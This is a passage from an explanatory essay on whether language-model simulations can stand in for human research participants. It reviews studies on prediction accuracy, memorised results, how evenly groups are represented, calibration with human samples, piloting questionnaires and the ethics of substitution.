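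Part of the difference lies in the questions. People's survey answers about politics and family are good evidence of their other answers on those subjects. Park's team estimate that the interviews directly revealed the answer to about one scored question in ten, even after the team removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. Peng's team used new studies on subjects as varied as luxury goods and storytelling. The interviews and surveys also didn't help predict how Park's participants would play economic games for real money. The simulated choices were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Participants' own choices differed by less (0.21) when they played again. The simulations leaned too far toward the choices that earn the most money.

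The two teams had also measured correlation differently. In their original version, Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each participant, while Peng's team calculated it across participants for each question. A twin that always gives the typical American answer would do well on the first measure, because its answers would reflect which statements most people agree with, but it would score zero on the second, because its answers would not vary from one participant to another.

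### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Some apparent successes may depend on the model's training data including descriptions of the experiment. Peng's twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic version of the test, but the effect disappeared in a new version, so the twins may have been reproducing the textbook result.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested the same worry in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed a few words to alter the meaning of 30 of the moral scenarios on which Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95. For example, "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating for the beard scenario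 rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

One of the four models, Centaur, should have had an advantage because Binz and colleagues made it by training Llama 3.1 70B further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They said it could simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words.

| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording |
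|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Centaur's ratings did change, by a little over half as much as people's, but often on different scenarios. It behaved almost exactly like the Llama model it came from, so the 10 million responses seem to have made little difference here. The evidence against these two models is weaker than that against the GPT models. The correlation between old and new ratings was higher for Llama and Centaur than for people, but after correcting for multiple tests, Schröder and colleagues could not rule out chance. They did find a significant difference for each model in a second test, of whether one regression line could fit both people and the model.

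All four models are based on technology from 2024 or earlier, and a model from late 2026 would very likely distinguish shaming an old man from shaving one. But even if it understood every sentence, it might still predict the average American's ratings of the reworded scenarios poorly. People disagreed more about most of these scenarios than about the originals, and some were very odd (in one, a neighbor paints his dog).

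### What the results mean for the representation objection

These studies give some support to Crockett and Messeri's objection that models misrepresent the people psychologists already overlook. Pew's larger errors for Black adults fit the objection, as does the greater accuracy of Peng's twins for people with more education and higher incomes. Wang and colleagues support it most directly, because they compared models with members of the groups themselves. Pew's result for Republicans is harder to reconcile with the objection. Republicans make up a large share of American voters and write plenty online, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the result.

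The *Nature* study counts slightly against the objection, since GPT-4 predicted treatment effects broadly well across American demographic groups. Park's results count against it more strongly. The simulation's accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups when it used only demographic facts. The gap shrank to 2.7 points when it used interviews and surveys, no larger than the gap in people's own consistency. The gap between income groups also shrank, though the one for religious attendance grew. So a model can represent some groups more evenly, at least when each member has given a two-hour interview about their life.

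Schröder's rewordings and the economic games neither support nor weaken the objection, because in both the models failed to imitate the ordinary American participants whom psychologists study most. The evidence also leaves out the people in the clinic example, who have never used the internet or answered a survey. Peng's, Park's and Schröder's participants all lived in the United States, and Park's team collected all their data in English.

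## If the answers match, can they be used in place of people?

Simulations are mostly useful for experiments that people haven't already taken part in, so someone who trusts GPT-4 because of its record on Hewitt and colleagues' 70 experiments will want to use it on a new one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this heuristic validation. Researchers show that simulated and human answers matched on some questions, then assume that they will match on related ones. The alternative is calibration, which also requires some human answers to the new question.

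Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for much exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing. They reject it for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis and reports the result as a finding. A confirmatory study normally comes with a margin of error, and a model's good record on old questions doesn't provide one for a new question.

### Small errors in the wrong place

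Before using simulated answers directly in an analysis, researchers would need to know that the model's training text did not include the study's questions or similar ones. Otherwise, the model may match people's answers to the old questions from memory. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only Hewitt and colleagues had compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions.

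Researchers would also need to know that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever they are studying. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give an average of $20 to a charity, and a model predicts $21 for Democrats and $19 for Republicans. The model is off by only a dollar for each group, and if the groups are the same size, its overall average is right. But it shows a $2 gap between the parties that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors, researchers would need human answers to the new question, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

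A silicon sample that matches people's answers in one analysis may not match them even in another analysis of the same data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) found that the choices researchers make in building a silicon sample can greatly change its estimates, even for simple effects. A setup that was accurate on one feature of the data was at best slightly more likely to be accurate on another.

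### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a city's adults agree with closing the main street on Sundays. Of 10,000 simulated participants, 62% agree. The researcher also asks 400 real people, chosen at random, and 50% agree. Simulated counterparts of those 400, built from their descriptions, give 60%. The model is ten points too high where the researcher can check it, so the corrected figure is 52%:

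$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \hat f(X_i)\right) = 0.62 + (0.50 - 0.60) = 0.52$$

Here $Y_i$ is a real person's answer, $\hat f(X_i)$ is the answer of that person's simulated counterpart, and $\hat f(\tilde X_j)$ is the answer of one of the 10,000. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it had given 92% and 90% instead of 62% and 60%, the result would still be 52%.

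The corrected figure differs from the 50% among real people because the counterparts of the 400 were slightly less favorable than the 10,000. This suggests that the 400 happened to include a few too many people of the kinds who oppose the plan. The researcher can decide how much weight to give that hint by rewriting the formula with a multiplier, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = 0.50 + \lambda\,(0.62 - 0.60)$$

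Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives 52%, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. Statisticians can choose $\lambda$ from the data so that, with large enough samples, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human answers alone.

The gain depends on how often a counterpart gives the same answer as the real person. For this example, the table shows how many people an ordinary survey would need to be equally precise.

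| How often the counterpart matches the person | With $\lambda = 1$ | With the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | about 200 people | 400 people |
| 70% | about 330 | about 480 |
| 80% | about 500 | about 630 |
| 90% | about 1,000 | about 1,110 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the researcher would do better to ignore the model unless the counterparts match about three quarters of the time.

Gains in real studies have been modest. In an earlier study, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another team started from 100 human answers to two large surveys and gained up to 14%. Better models may raise these figures, but there is a limit, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

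Calibration therefore lets researchers recruit fewer people mainly when a study needs a very large sample, each participant is expensive and the model predicts individuals fairly well. For the street survey, a 13% gain would be equivalent to adding 52 people, and most researchers would find recruiting them easier than calibrating a model. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to estimate a model's bias would be just as happy using those answers alone. They think calibration is more likely to be worth the extra work for something like a health intervention, where precision matters a great deal and the budget is fixed.

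The method also doesn't work for populations that researchers can't sample. The 400 people must come from the same population that the 10,000 descriptions represent, so a sample of internet users wouldn't correct a simulation of people who have never been online.

### Consistent answers and missing respondents

Simulations can be repeated at little cost, so researchers may mistake a stable result for a correct one. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether stable results were also correct. Their research center's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarizes the study in *Consistently Wrong* (2026). They repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three human samples for comparison. Altogether they had 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

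A model asked for a batch of respondents in a single prompt had an average pass rate of 0.59 for consistency across the waves. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, close to the human samples' 0.87. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, so a simulation can easily give consistent answers that don't match people's.

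A silicon sample can get every percentage right and still combine opinions in ways that no real person does. Suppose half a town supports the Sunday closure, and the same half supports a new bus lane. A silicon sample could show 50% support for each plan while a quarter of its members support the closure and oppose the bus lane, which nobody in the town does.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem using 100 questions from each of two US surveys. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated respondent, based on all their answers. To capture the people whom the simulation covers badly, they took the 95th percentile of these distances and divided it by the same figure for distances between real respondents. A ratio of 1 means the silicon sample covers the population as well as another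 human sample would.

| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

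The method in the third row isn't designed to imitate a person, but it still beats all six uncorrected models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because both statistical methods used answers from the people they were meant to match. The six models were also fairly small, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't beat the statistical model in the last row either.

Correcting the percentages helped, but it didn't fully repair the combinations of answers. So a researcher who has corrected a silicon sample's overall support for the street closure still can't assume the sample shows which other opinions the supporters hold.

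### What to make of a surprising answer

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, imagine a model giving a surprising judgment about a moral scenario that no researcher has shown to people. Some people might judge the scenario the same way, but the model may have reacted to an odd detail in the prompt, or the scenario may be unlike anything in its training text. Harding and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which explanation is right without further work on human participants.

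The paper also discusses a compromise, based on Dillion and colleagues' advice to let simulated data shift a researcher's beliefs slightly. It doesn't object to this. If GPT-4 rates controlled forest burns as morally good, a researcher can be slightly more confident that some people would agree. But Crockett and Messeri point out that "not all useful evidence is admissible scientific evidence". Many things can shift a belief slightly, including a colleague's hunch that nobody would publish as data.

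Bayes' rule shows how far the middle course can go. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that most people approve of a certain act, and the model approves of it. Suppose also that the model gets the majority view right 90% of the time, whichever way the majority leans. The chance that most people approve is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

That is a large shift, but it leaves the researcher only about 50% sure, so the next step is still to ask people. If the researcher had already been 90% sure, the model's answer would add little, raising this to about 99%.

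The researcher also needs a basis for the 90% figure. A model's record on familiar scenarios would give too high an estimate, as Schröder and colleagues' rewordings showed. Running the prompt a thousand times wouldn't help, because if the model gets the scenario wrong once, it will probably get it wrong every time.

Harding and colleagues overstate their case a little. If a model had made many surprising predictions about moral judgments and most had turned out to be right, researchers would have good reason to believe the next one. But they would have needed human participants to build that record, and would need more to keep it up to date. Harding and colleagues point out that moral opinion can change quickly, as American attitudes toward LGBT issues did in the 2000s.

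### Measuring opinion and forecasting events

A forecaster gets such a record without running any studies, because events show which forecasts were right. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasts, which predict a future outcome, from measurements, which put a number on something that exists now. Pollsters try to measure the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today, but that share is much less definite than the number of ballots cast for the candidate.

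Many experts think they can forecast an election without talking to voters, using economic growth, the president's approval rating and whether the incumbent is running. Recht is skeptical of silicon samples but calls language models excellent at prediction. He mentions new work by Eva Vivalt, who found that models could predict the results of randomized trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

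The charity choosing between fundraising letters can therefore judge a model by its past forecasts, but a researcher measuring opinion on the street closure has no later event to check the answers against. If the silicon sample gives 62% and the true figure is 52%, the researcher has to ask people to find the error.

People's survey answers aren't a perfect standard either. Recht liked the Pew study that found differences between simulated and real samples, but he asks which was right, and whether to trust an online survey panel. The same doubt applies to calibration, which moves the simulated figure toward the human sample's. If supporters of the street closure were more willing to join the survey, the corrected 52% would be too high. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that can adjust for an unrepresentative sample if researchers correctly model either who took part or how people answer.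 They also note that researchers have spent years learning why human answers go wrong and how to detect it. Researchers have much less experience with the errors of language models.

### If the simulation were perfect

Agnew and colleagues would object to replacing people with a model even if it answered every question exactly as those people would. They argue that substitution conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding. Of the sixteen substitution proposals they reviewed, they judged ten to be in favor of the idea, five mixed and one critical.

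Crockett and Messeri use "representation" to mean bringing people's needs and perspectives into a project and responding when these change. Inclusion means giving people some power over the project. Participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper. A perfect simulation might predict that participants would complain, but there would be no participants to demand a response.

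This objection is strongest where participants help set a project's goals, as Agnew and colleagues think they should. Someone filling in a ten-minute online questionnaire has very little power over the research. Agnew and colleagues know that researchers often call such shallow involvement "participation", so their argument counts against many ordinary surveys as well as simulated ones. They leave room for substitution, suggesting that researchers ask communities whether they want to give up their role and let those communities supervise the models that stand in for them.

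In Agnew and colleagues' argument about understanding, a researcher is comparing two website designs when an alien enters the laboratory and nudges the mouse, which records a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher would take a 2 from a human participant as a preference for the first design, because the researcher can imagine sitting in the same chair and choosing 2 for that reason. The researcher can't do this with the alien. Agnew and colleagues grant that a model trained on human writing is less foreign than an alien, but they doubt that researchers can put themselves in its place.

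Perfect accuracy would weaken this objection. If researchers knew that people would choose 2 whenever the model did, they could treat the model as an instrument and interpret the people's choice, much as a doctor uses a thermometer to learn about a patient. But if a researcher followed up by asking the model why it chose 2, its fluent reply might have little to do with how it produced the number, and accuracy on the scale wouldn't guarantee that people would give the same reason.

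In *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, a book chapter posted on PhilArchive, D'Alessandro and Thompson raise a problem that would remain even if silicon samples were statistically identical to human ones. Researchers might drift toward topics suited to silicon samples, such as behavior closely related to language. D'Alessandro and Thompson call this a streetlight effect, and it resembles Messeri and Crockett's monoculture. They admit that human researchers have blind spots too, but think those are easier to manage because scientists already know how to check for publication bias or control for placebo effects.

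### The case for piloting

Most of these objections are much weaker when a simulation is only a trial run for a human study. D'Alessandro and Thompson describe a project in which GPT-4 reviewed a questionnaire and picked out three flawed items. Independent research had also found problems with two of them. The best revised version combined nine items written by people with three written by GPT-4.

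The model worked as an editor in that project, but models are less useful as practice test-takers. When researchers gave six widely used models established tests of emotional intelligence, the models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%, so a pilot on the models would have made the tests look much too easy. Harding and colleagues raise a similar problem with questionnaires. A pilot should reveal which wording people misunderstand, but language models are too good at processing text to make the same mistakes.

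A pilot study on Centaur, the model trained further on human responses, could also mislead researchers. D'Alessandro and Thompson report that Centaur could predict some choices better than traditional cognitive models even after researchers deleted the task description from the prompt. It had probably learned patterns such as people's habit of repeating earlier choices. A psychologist who tested new instructions on Centaur might therefore wrongly conclude that the instructions made no difference.

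Researchers also hope to use simulations to choose which hypotheses to test, but false alarms can make this almost useless. In Cui and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but it also produced significant effects in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found none. At those rates, if a laboratory had 100 hypotheses and 10 were true, the simulation would support about 8 of the true ones and 64 of the false ones. Testing only the supported hypotheses would raise the share of true ones from 10% to about 11%. Ranking hypotheses by the size of the predicted effect should work better, given GPT-4's results in Hewitt and colleagues' study.

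Some pilot studies don't require the model to predict how people will respond. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests asking a model to generate datasets under different assumptions about an effect's size and how much it varies from person to person. Researchers can then check whether their planned sample and analysis would be adequate, without assuming that any of the datasets is correct.

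### Studies that could harm people

Agnew and colleagues concede that the practical shortcomings of current models don't undermine the argument for protecting participants from risk, and that some researchers might consider the protection worth the drawbacks. The argument is most convincing when the human task isn't meant to produce evidence about people. One proposal they reviewed would use a model instead of workers to trick AI systems into generating harmful content. The workers would avoid the material, and nobody would have to treat the model's output as a finding about human psychology.

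Aher and colleagues' example of working out what to say to a suicidal person is a much harder case. Researchers could try different messages on simulated people and recommend the one that worked best. But if a crisis line adopted it without further testing, the first real people to hear it would be callers in danger who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. It would be safer for researchers to use the simulation to suggest messages, have clinicians review them, and test the ones they approve in a closely supervised trial with people who have consented.
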